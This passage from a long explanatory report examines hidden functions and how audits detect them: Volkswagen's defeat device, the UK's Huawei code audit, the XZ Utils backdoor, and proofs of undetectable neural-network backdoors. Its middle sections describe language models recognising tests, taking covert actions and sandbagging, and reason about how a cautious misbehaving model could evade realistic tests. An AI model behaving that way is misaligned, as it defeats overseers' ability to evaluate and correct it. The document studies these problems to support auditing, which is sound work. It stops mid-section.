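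The logic that recognised the test appears on page 3,102 of an 8,771-page Bosch document. Its name translates as "customer-specific acoustic condition", which suggests a setting for engine noise. Its operations were ordinary for an engine controller, which reads temperatures, looks up values on stored curves and switches between settings. Bosch wrote the code and Volkswagen supplied the values it used, so a reviewer who saw only the logic would not have known which driving patterns it matched. Plotting the curves next to the published test cycles makes the purpose clear.

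Contag and colleagues wrote a program, CurveDiff, to do this automatically. It searches the software for code that checks whether the distance driven lies between the values of two curves at the same elapsed time. It then extracts the curves and compares them with known test cycles.

The researchers tried CurveDiff on 963 firmware images and completed the analysis of 924. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of these (44%), including 333 with at least one active test profile. In the other 73, the curves contained values that no journey could match, which disabled the check. For 247 images, the researchers confirmed that the condition affected the settings for exhaust recirculation.

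The 44% is not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the other 518 images contained another kind of defeat device. For example, CurveDiff would miss the one that Contag and colleagues found by hand in the Fiat 500X. The car's software reduced the cleaning of a catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard test. This requires only a timer, which arguably does not contradict Fiat Chrysler's earlier denial that its diesels could detect a laboratory test.

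### New tests after 2015

A car with Volkswagen's device passed the standard test as reliably as a clean car. Passing therefore provided no evidence that a car lacked the device, however many times the test was repeated.

On 25 September 2015 the EPA (2015) told manufacturers to expect additional tests under any conditions that might reasonably occur in normal use, but it did not publish the new cycles. CARB announced similar measures, and by 2 November its unconventional cycles had shown the same suspicious behaviour in an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with larger engines, which years of standard tests had not revealed. CARB reported that Volkswagen and Audi officials then told the regulators that the problem extended to all their 3-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2016.

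Before the scandal, the EPA already tested heavy trucks on the road, but it had left cars out because diesel cars contributed less than 1% of nitrogen oxide emissions from vehicles. A working group in Europe was also preparing to add road tests to the approval process. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 modern diesel cars, using European data mostly from members of that group.

After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. The University of Michigan reports that about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory. Many manufacturers said their engines reduced emission controls for legally permitted reasons. Road tests can therefore reveal excess pollution without showing whether a defeat device caused it. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* proposes a seven-step series of vehicle tests to narrow down the cause by looking for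 unjustified changes in emission control.

### Evaluation awareness in language models

Language models can also behave differently under test, even if nobody has written a rule that tells them to. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. A score of 0.83 means that, given a random test transcript and a random real one, the model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time.

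A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently as a result. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and OpenAI examined the link between recognition and behaviour in their 2025 study *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to consult a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately failing a test. Across 26 kinds of test, the training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions from 13% to 0.4%.

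The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if it showed awareness of a test and more if it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from recognising tests, in which case the rate of covert actions in real use would be higher than 0.4%.

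Developers now report evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. In Apollo's tests the figure was 58%, compared with 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. These rates depend heavily on how artificial the scenarios are, and they count only suspicions that the model put into words.

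By February 2026 the problem had prevented an audit from reaching a conclusion. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo saw no flagrant misconduct in its preliminary tests but declined to give a formal assessment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often. Declining was more informative than reporting a clean result, which readers might have taken as evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

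### Models that underperform on purpose

Volkswagen's cars performed better in emissions tests than on the road. When a developer or regulator tests a model for dangerous abilities, the risk is instead that the model deliberately does badly and so appears safer than it is. Researchers call this sandbagging.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested ways to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study from December 2025. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models. The second team could not reliably distinguish them from the honest ones.

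Black-box tests failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. An auditor who sees only wrong answers cannot easily tell whether a model is incapable or is underperforming on purpose. Probes, small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, seemed more promising, but the auditors could not rely on their results.

Further training worked best at recovering the hidden ability. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. However, training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor who treated every improvement as proof of sandbagging would have raised false alarms. The institute recommended using such training to remove possible sandbagging before measuring a model's abilities, which doesn't require knowing whether the model was sandbagging.

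### Whether more realistic tests solve the problem

Realistic tests work well against a system that misbehaves often and recognises tests imperfectly. Suppose a model identifies 90% of tests and misbehaves whenever it does not detect one. Each test then has a 10% chance of exposing it. If the tests are varied enough to be independent, the model has about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 of them (0.9^50). Volkswagen's device was similarly vulnerable because the cars polluted on almost every ordinary journey.

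A more cautious system is much harder to catch. Suppose it misbehaves only when it has very strong evidence that it is in real use, which happens in 1% of real cases and one test in 10,000. Even after 10,000 independent tests, it has a 37% chance of remaining undetected. Its caution also limits the harm it does, so realistic tests have some value even when they find nothing. A carmaker would gain little from software that polluted on only 1% of journeys, but a model with access to important systems might need only one opportunity to do serious harm.

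Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by replaying real users' conversations or running the model on copies of real company systems. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also try to suppress the recognition. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by inhibiting internal activity associated with artificial scenarios, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Inhibiting that activity may also disturb other behaviour, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret.

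None of these methods helps much if a secret phrase triggers the hidden function, because the function can then stay hidden even if the model can't distinguish tests from real use.

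## The British state's audit of Huawei's source code

Reading source code can expose a hidden function that testing misses. The British government relied on this method to manage the risk from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer whose equipment was widespread in British telecommunications networks. From 2010, security-vetted specialists examined Huawei's source code, and an oversight board published annual reports on their work from 2015 to 2021. Few outside audits of source code have been so extensive and public. The specialists found hundreds of flaws but could not tell from them whether any were deliberate.

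### An auditor on Huawei's payroll

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the government. Huawei owned and paid for the centre but could not freely choose who worked there. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and recruits worked under escort until they had it. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers.

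The government set up the Oversight Board in 2014. The head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from Huawei, government departments and the operators BT and Vodafone. If the members could not agree, GCHQ decided. The Board advised the National Security Adviser on whether the centre was independent and competent, but did not evaluate equipment itself.

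Huawei supplied source code and hardware on request, and the centre built copies of the operators' networks to test the equipment in. The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) records 39 completed product evaluations in 2018 and 42 in 2019.

Auditors paid by the company they audit have a conflict of interest, so the government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check every year whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) describes a check that produced no high- or medium-priority findings, and later checks raised no major concerns either. Ernst & Young did find some lapses, including three reports of low-impact flaws in 2019 that reached Huawei before they reached the NCSC and the operators. The accountants did not assess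 the centre's technical work.

A more serious problem was that the NCSC lacked the sole discretion it was supposed to have over which products the centre examined. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) mentions a contractual matter that limited this discretion in practice. The Board was right to object, because a company that can influence which products the auditors examine can steer them away from one with a backdoor, even if the auditors are otherwise independent.

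### Six years without the complete code

In 2011 the centre first tried to show that the source code it was reading was the code in the delivered equipment, by compiling it and comparing the result with the program that Huawei shipped. The HCSEC Oversight Board later explained that the test failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it the following year. According to the board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), all the new packages contained more code than the old ones. Before the full code arrived, no source review could have found a backdoor in the missing part.

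Even with the full code, the centre could not reliably rebuild the products. Some of Huawei's compilers could give different results from the same source code. Huawei's build virtual machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and the centre could not easily recreate many of the build environments. Engineers from Huawei and the centre worked on four trial products, and at first they could rebuild only one consistently. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks could not provide. In March 2019, eight years after the first attempt, the HCSEC Oversight Board still could not be confident that the centre was reading the code that ran in British networks.

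By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight product builds to their source code. It accepted differences between files if it could explain them, whereas reproducible builds require identical files. Huawei promised to make such matching possible, from December 2020, for all official releases of its network equipment sold in Britain. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei treated it as a special project rather than part of its normal build process.

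A match also covered only one version of one product. In 2019 Britain's four operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to examine each separately. Huawei said the versions all belonged to a global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on reviews in other countries.

### Seventy copies of one library

In 2019, the HCSEC Oversight Board published a comparison of code quality in two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base stations. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections, from four releases, along with 304 partial copies. When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, developers have to find and repair every copy that has it. The newer version had six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities,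 some dating back to 2006.

The centre also counted risky functions. In C, the function `memcpy` copies data without checking whether the destination has room for it. An attacker who controls the data may be able to overwrite neighbouring memory and take over the program. Safer versions check the size first, and Huawei's own rules had required secure coding since 2013. The centre examined the program on a circuit board that handles traffic from untrusted networks:

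| Type of function | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | 11% |
| Copying text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | 22% |
| Formatting text | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | 9% |

Some calls that looked safe in the source code were not. The centre found definitions that worked like this one:

```
#define SAFE_COPY(dest, room, src, count)   memcpy(dest, src, count)
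```

Where a programmer writes `SAFE_COPY`, the compiler substitutes the ordinary `memcpy` and discards `room`, the size of the destination. A reviewer who has not seen the definition will think the program checks the size. Another definition called the safe function but passed it the length of the data as the size of the destination, so the check always succeeded. The Board wrote that such definitions made a code auditor's job exceptionally hard, and that developers might be actively hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

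Across all products, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The problems included default passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors in code that anyone on the network could reach. Some serious vulnerabilities that the centre had already reported remained in later versions.

In 2019 it found critical flaws in broadband equipment that could be reached from customers' connections. Huawei fixed them on time, but the fix added a command that switched off the product's extra layers of protection. The NCSC attributed this to Huawei's poor process for fixing flaws, and the HCSEC Oversight Board called it a complete lack of security awareness.

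### What "limited assurance" meant

From 2018 the Board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the national security risks from Huawei's equipment. In accounting, "limited assurance" is a defined term for an audit with less checking than one giving "reasonable assurance". The Board did not use the term in this sense, since the centre was checking more products than before.

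The HCSEC Oversight Board said in 2019 that its assurance concerned whether the centre could continue to give operators and the government the information they needed to manage the risks. It was not commenting on how secure British networks were at the time. Even limited assurance was possible only because the centre already knew the existing equipment's defects fairly well. As a last resort, the NCSC could tell Huawei how to repair that equipment. The Board expected the risks from new products to be harder to manage.

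The phrase was therefore not an estimate of how likely the equipment was to contain a backdoor. None of these reports gives the centre's detection rate for planted flaws, and the number of vulnerabilities it found does not show what share it missed.

Assurance stayed limited in 2020. A year later the Board reported that Huawei had repaired all the vulnerabilities the centre had found during 2020, but that overall quality had not improved. The NCSC expected to be able to offer better assurance under a planned telecommunications security law.

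### Why the flaws did not reveal intent

In 2019 and 2020 the NCSC said it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. It described them as failures of basic engineering that a range of attackers could exploit. The range of possible attackers is reasonable evidence against a state backdoor, because an intelligence service would usually prefer one that only it can use, such as the trap door with a secret key that Karger and Schell planted in Multics. But a service that cared more about deniability might prefer an ordinary memory error, even though others might find it.

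The NCSC also judged only the origin of the defects that the centre had identified, so an undiscovered backdoor would not have contradicted its statement.

Reviewers cannot tell a bug planted to look like a mistake from a real mistake. Nor would one planted bug among several hundred flaws make the total suspicious, since the number found varies by far more than one from year to year. Finding hundreds of flaws should therefore hardly change the estimated probability that someone planted one.

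Even signs of concealment may prove little, as Huawei's disguised `memcpy` shows. Someone had apparently made unsafe code look safe. The simplest explanation is that developers wanted to satisfy the company's coding rules without rewriting old code, which would also explain why they had switched off warnings from automated analysis tools. But a saboteur protecting a planted memory error could have written the same definition. The command that turned off security protections in the broadband equipment is similarly ambiguous. In well-kept code, either discovery would have been alarming enough to start an investigation.

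Such an investigation would need records from outside the code. The NCSC expected Huawei to be able to trace each program to its source code and to the people who wrote it. Huawei's records were too poor to allow this for much of its product range, although they improved for some products in 2019. Because of this bad engineering, a saboteur could have hidden a deliberate flaw among many accidental ones and had a good chance of remaining anonymous.

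The centre could rate Huawei's engineering with some precision, because reviewers can count signs of quality. It could also get flaws repaired whether or not they were deliberate, but it could not rule out that some were deliberate.

### Huawei's reply and the 2020 decision

Huawei (2019) claimed that the 2019 findings confirmed its equipment had no backdoors. This went well beyond the NCSC's statement, which concerned only known defects. Huawei did accept the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving it. The Board described the $2 billion as a proposed initial budget for activities that Huawei had yet to specify.

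Huawei made a better argument a year later when it called for all manufacturers to undergo an equally strict evaluation, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. The Board published no comparable counts for Huawei's competitors. Its figures show that Huawei broke its own rules and fell short of what the NCSC considered good industry practice, but not how much worse its code was than a rival's.

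On 14 July 2020 the government decided that operators must remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. The decision followed a tightening of American export rules in May, not the discovery of a backdoor. The new rules restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the NCSC feared the restrictions would leave it and the centre unable to provide sufficient assurance for some products. Huawei had already begun replacing American components in 2019, and the centre expected to have to do much more work on hardware to be as confident about the redesigned products as about the earlier ones.

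The American sanctions also applied to the centre itself, because it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, and they delayed some of its testing tools. In November 2020 the centre moved to a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly.

The June 2021 report appears to be the last the government published. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeats a *Telegraph* report that Nadine Dorries, then the minister responsible, had decided to stop publication. The centre was still working in Banbury at that time, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*. The Board no longer exists. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* quotes the technology department as saying "stronger departmental governance arrangements"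 have replaced it. It is unclear from this whether the centre still operates, and without published reports outsiders cannot judge its work.

### The terms of AI audits in 2026

Lawmakers who require audits of AI developers face the same choices about who pays, what the auditors examine and what access they get. In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most capable models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

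The Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. As in Huawei's case, the audited company pays. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the payment must not depend on the result, and the auditor must have no other financial interest in the developer. A developer can presumably still choose a different auditor the following year, so auditors have a reason to avoid being difficult. GCHQ's role in appointing the Banbury centre's managers limited that pressure.

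The Illinois audit is much narrower in scope than the centre's work. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as a check of whether the developer complies with the law and an assessment of its internal compliance controls. This resembles Ernst & Young's annual check of the centre's procedures more than the centre's reading of source code. The law also requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must cover cybersecurity and third-party evaluations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Based on these descriptions, the law itself does not require a search for backdoors, but if a developer's framework promised one, an auditor could check whether it had taken place.

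The law entitles auditors to the materials reasonably necessary for their work. Checking compliance may require documents and interviews but not a model's weights, so the law does not guarantee the access that a search for hidden functions might require.

State Senator John Curran complained in May that the bill would let his next-door neighbour act as an auditor, as WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports. Legislators then added rules on who qualifies, and the law now requires technical expertise. The Huawei Oversight Board's reports contained its full analysis, with no confidential annex, whereas Illinois developers may redact the audit reports they publish. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports, although developers must keep them for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

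California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would instead regulate the auditors. They would have to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on conflicts of interest, but enrolment would not give them access to any model. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it cannot oblige a developer to let auditors search for hidden functions.

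## The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024

XZ Utils is a free set of compression programs that most Linux systems include. One unpaid maintainer approved changes and published releases, and a volunteer later became the second maintainer. In February 2024 the second maintainer added a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key take over a server through SSH, the usual way to log in to a Linux machine remotely. A software developer found it about five weeks later, after his logins had become slow.

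### How a compression library reached the login service

Much of XZ Utils is in a library, liblzma, which other programs load to compress or unpack data. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that use XZ Utils.

OpenSSH, the program that handles SSH logins, does not itself need the compression library liblzma. But Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified OpenSSH to notify systemd, which starts and supervises services, when it was ready. To send that message, OpenSSH loaded systemd's library, which in turn loaded liblzma.

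A library shares memory with the program that loads it, so code in liblzma could alter OpenSSH. The backdoor used ifunc, a legitimate feature that lets a library run code at start-up to choose the fastest version of a function. Freund's (2024) message announcing the discovery, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes how the backdoor used this start-up step to replace a function that OpenSSH calls to check digital signatures. If a login request contained a command prepared with the attacker's key, the replacement ran it before the login check was complete. For anyone without the key, including testers, login worked as usual.

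### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first patch, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Jia Tan later sent useful patches, and Collin accepted several.

In April 2022 other people began to complain about delays. "Jigar Kumar" wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer, and "Dennis Ens" urged Collin to hand over part of his work. Collin replied in June that XZ Utils was an unpaid hobby and that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He added that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Russ Cox thinks the complainers were probably invented, because many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet.

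Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of December 2022 and was publishing releases by March 2023. According to The Intercept (2024), a co-maintainer did not need anyone else's approval to add code.

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, found from the project's history that Jia Tan had contributed more documentation and translation than program code. That work earned trust and attracted little scrutiny. Only eight of Jia Tan's commits, or recorded changes, were malicious, all of them from 2024. They say that even in hindsight such a record is hard to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic volunteer. A background check based on past contributions would have counted in Jia Tan's favour.

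It is less clear who else took part. In June 2023 someone using the name "Hans Jansen" contributed the ifunc code that the backdoor later needed. The code could have been an honest improvement, but someone using the same name urged Debian in March 2024 to adopt the backdoored release.

### The checks that the backdoor escaped

Anyone reviewing the source code would have had to find the backdoor in two compressed files presented as test data. Testing a compression library requires unusual and damaged files, which reviewers cannot read as text. The project's documentation had long stated that many such files had no source code because they were made by hand. *Closing the Chain* (2025) reports that Jia Tan added the two files on 23 February 2024, while Collin was taking a break from the internet. One clue to the backdoor was that no test used these files.

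The files did nothing until a build script extracted the hidden code. That script was in the release archive, the package of source code that distributions download, but not in the public repository, where developers follow changes. Release archives often differ from repositories because maintainers add generated files to make building easier. The archive of version 5.8.1, a later release without the backdoor, contains a generated script of more than 26,000 lines that is not in the repository.

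Packagers could check the maintainer's signature on the archive, but Jia Tan had signed it. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (Kekäläinen, 2025) describes one small clue for someone comparing the build script with other copies. The script's version number was 30, whereas the versions in other Debian packages were numbered 3 or 5.

Automated tests were unlikely to run the hidden code because the build script checked its surroundings first. In outline:

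```
when building liblzma:
    if building a Debian or Red Hat-style package on 64-bit x86 Linux:
        extract the hidden code and add it to the library
    otherwise:
        build the library normally
```

An auditor who downloaded the archive and compiled it by hand would therefore have got a clean library. Even in an affected package, the backdoor activated only inside the login service, and it stayed off if it detected certain debugging tools.

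Jia Tan had also persuaded Google to leave out ifunc when testing XZ Utils with OSS-Fuzz, its service for running fuzzers on open-source software. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google approved this quickly because the request came from a maintainer. The change may have made little difference, since the fuzzers would probably not have tested a library built as a Debian or Red Hat package.

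### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who worked on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that SSH logins on Debian's development version were using a lot of processor time. When he timed an attempt to log in as a nonexistent user, the refusal took 0.8 seconds with the new version of the library, up from 0.3 with the old one. The backdoor was slow because it searched tables of function names in memory each time the login service started a new process.

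Freund had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects faulty use of memory. He recorded which instructions the processor ran and found where the sequence changed when the backdoor was active. At first he suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but the backdoor was in the project's own release. He notified Debian privately on 28 March 2024 and published his findings the next day.

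Red Hat's distributions had shown Valgrind errors as early as 4 March. Jia Tan responded with a misleading fix, then replaced the two test files with versions that removed the errors. The commit message said the new files would be easier to reproduce. Users normally report odd results to the maintainer, and as maintainer, Jia Tan could explain them away and repair the backdoor.

The affected versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, had reached Debian's unstable and testing branches, Fedora's development branch and the beta of Fedora 40. Most were pre-release systems. XZ Utils is widely used, but its users were not yet widely exposed because the stable distributions on which most servers run had not adopted the new versions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

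### Freund's search and a planned audit

Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor without looking for one. He noticed something the software did on his own machine and traced it to its cause. This gave him one advantage over an auditor with a list of likely hiding places, because he could find the code even in a file few people would think to read.

Auditors conducting a planned review might have noticed the same delay and dismissed it. With a fixed scope and deadline, they are unlikely to spend days investigating half a second of processor time in a login service when they were hired to review a compression library. They could still adapt Freund's method by timing common operations before and after an update and asking for an explanation of any large change. The jump from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds would have stood out in such a test. But legitimate updates also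 change timings, and the backdoor would have caused little measurable delay if it had searched the tables faster.

Kekäläinen, a Debian developer, audited the package and concluded that a diligent packager could not reasonably have caught the backdoor by reading it. He thought that without the delay, it would probably have stayed hidden for months or years. He knew about the backdoor when he made this judgement, but the packagers who had imported the affected releases into Debian, Fedora and other distributions did not, and he notes that none of them spotted anything odd at that stage. The delay was a side effect of the backdoor and led to its discovery, as a side effect had with the Multics trap door at General Motors.

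### Building from the repository

If distributions had built XZ Utils from the repository, they would have received the two test files but not the script that extracted the backdoor code from them, and the backdoor would have stayed inactive. Arch Linux switched to building from the repository on 28 March 2024.

In the Debian discussion *Re: Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the script there. That is likely, since Jia Tan could write to both the repository and the release tarballs. A reply pointed out that developers increasingly build and test from the repository. Putting the script there would therefore have exposed it to more developers, making discovery more likely but not certain.

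Switching to builds from the repository is also difficult. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on. Only 10 used an archive generated automatically from the repository, and the researchers could not identify the exact origin of the code for nine packages. NixOS, another distribution, needs XZ Utils at an early stage to unpack other programs. Building XZ Utils from the repository would require Autoconf, a tool that itself requires XZ Utils.

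### Reproducible builds

An ordinary reproducible build would have missed this backdoor, because the source archive already contained it.

Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposes building the program twice, once from the archive and once from the repository, and comparing the results. The archive may contain thousands of extra lines, but they should not change the finished program. Malka tried this on version 5.6.1 in NixOS, and the two builds produced matching libraries because NixOS did not meet the backdoor's build conditions. When he set a variable that made the build look like a Red Hat package, the library built from the archive was 258 KB instead of 210 KB and contained a function name known from the backdoor.

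Debian and Fedora met the conditions, so the comparison would probably have exposed the backdoor there before release. The comparison would not have exposed a backdoor whose extraction script was also in the repository, because both builds would have contained the backdoor.

### Keeping unneeded libraries out of the login service

Removing liblzma from the login service would have disabled the backdoor without revealing it. Arch Linux and Gentoo had not altered OpenSSH to work with systemd, so their login services never loaded liblzma. On 29 February 2024, a month before the discovery, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma automatically. The project accepted the change on 5 March as part of an effort to reduce dependencies. Russ Cox believes the change would have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it.

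This remedy also works against unknown backdoors, because code that a service never loads cannot alter the service from within. But an attacker could choose a library that the service needs. Debian's package installer also uses XZ compression and runs with administrator privileges.

Lins and colleagues suggest confining such libraries to separate processes with few permissions, as web browsers and Android already do with some risky code. A compression library confined this way could not have rewritten OpenSSH's memory. Developers would need to do considerable work for each program, and passing data between processes takes time.

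### Paying maintainers

Funding might have kept Jia Tan from becoming a maintainer, though it would not have exposed the hidden code. Collin was overworked, and the pressure campaign exploited that. A paid maintainer could have refused unwanted help or found time to review a colleague's changes. Lins and colleagues add that financially secure maintainers are more expensive to bribe.

Review by a second maintainer would have helped only if the reviewer noticed the problem. In late February 2024 Jia Tan disabled XZ's use of Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do, by adding a small typing error to the test for it. The test always failed, so XZ was built as if Landlock were unavailable. Collin is listed as the committer of the change, and Russ Cox thinks Collin probably missed the error. A funding programme could also have paid Jia Tan, who for two years did the kind of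 work that such programmes want to support.

### Scanning with language models

A language model might have caught the altered build script, but there is little evidence either way. Kekäläinen suggests giving a model the differences between two releases and asking it to identify suspicious changes. His example compares later, clean releases, so it does not show whether a model would have caught this backdoor.

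The script's new lines searched the source files and ran what they extracted. This is suspicious, although legitimate scripts of this kind also contain commands that run other commands. A model given only the repository would have had much less evidence, just two unreadable files and a plausible commit message. Repeating the experiment with the real release would now prove little, since models trained after March 2024 probably had descriptions of the attack in their training data. Researchers would need to plant a new backdoor of the same design.

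Przymus and Durieux warn that AI models could also help attackers by generating the steady supply of believable contributions that took Jia Tan two years to produce.

### Changes up to 2026

After the discovery, Debian stopped its package builds and reinstalled the build machines in case the backdoor had spread to them. Ubuntu postponed a beta release by a week and rebuilt all its packages. Collin reviewed nearly three years of changes and released a clean version in May 2024. The project later had more contributors than before the attack, including a new second maintainer.

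In August 2025, the security company Binarly found the backdoor still present in at least 35 Linux images on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made systems. Debian declined to remove its affected images, old development builds that it kept as a historical record.

In May 2026 Debian began requiring new packages to be reproducible before they can enter its testing branch (*bits from the release team*, 2026). Existing packages may not become less reproducible, although maintainers can request exceptions (*Re: bits from the release team*, 2026). Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that over 98% of packages already passed. The rule would not have stopped the backdoored XZ Utils, because the check rebuilds each package from the source that Debian already has.

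Differences between archives and repositories remained a problem for longer. In late 2025 Kekäläinen knew of no Debian system that verified whether its source packages came from the original projects. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* proposes making the archives reproducible, so that people can review the repository instead. PostgreSQL, the project Freund works on, already makes its archives reproducible.

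In April 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation warned that unknown people had been seeking to become maintainers of JavaScript projects through similar pressure. The foundations advised projects to watch for friendly but unusually persistent newcomers. Following that advice could stop an attack before there is any code to audit, but it would also cast suspicion on some of the volunteers whom understaffed projects need.

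## The proof that some neural-network backdoors cannot be detected

After Freund traced the XZ backdoor to its source, other people could analyze how it worked. That may be impossible with a neural network, because a trainer can choose weights that show no trace of a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some networks, no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

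The proofs concern classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a few classes. For example, a bank might hire a company to train a classifier that reads loan applications and approves or refuses them. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications that the company has never seen. A dishonest company could pass this check and still keep a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell approvals to applicants.

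### What "undetectable" means

The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares an honest training procedure, which returns a classifier, with a dishonest one, which returns a classifier and a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can turn any input into a very similar one that the classifier puts in the opposite class. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can determine which procedure produced a given model.

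A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, as the length of a key does. For every efficient test, the difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or 1 over any other fixed power of n as n grows.

If a test flags backdoored and honest models at the same rate, a clean result does not change the probability that a model has a backdoor. Auditors could make the test more sensitive, but the rate at which it flags honest models would rise by almost the same amount.

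A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that only queries the model can distinguish it from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can do so even when given a complete description of the model.

### A trigger that nobody else can forge

The black-box result relies on digital signatures. A signer has a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check a signature, but only the holder of the signing key can produce a valid one in a reasonable time.

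The dishonest trainer takes a finished classifier and adds a check for whether part of each input is a valid digital signature of the rest. If it is, the altered model returns the class the signer asked for. Otherwise it returns the original classifier's answer.

The original and altered models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A black-box test can tell them apart only by submitting such an input, which would require forging a signature without the signing key. If nobody can forge signatures efficiently, no efficient black-box test can succeed. The theorem applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist.

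Even auditors who have the weights cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor, because the model contains only the verification key. A hidden password would protect the attacker less, since anyone who reads the code can use it. But the auditors might notice the signature check, which a loan classifier does not need. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check, so they do not claim that this backdoor is white-box undetectable.

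The paper proves that the backdoor can remain fully intact even if the bank trains the model a little further. Anyone can convert a network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and does not change at all under gradient descent, the usual training method.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box result covers a much narrower kind of training, known as random Fourier features. The network has a single hidden layer. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random from a bell-shaped distribution and never adjusts them. Training determines only how much each resulting feature counts towards the answer:

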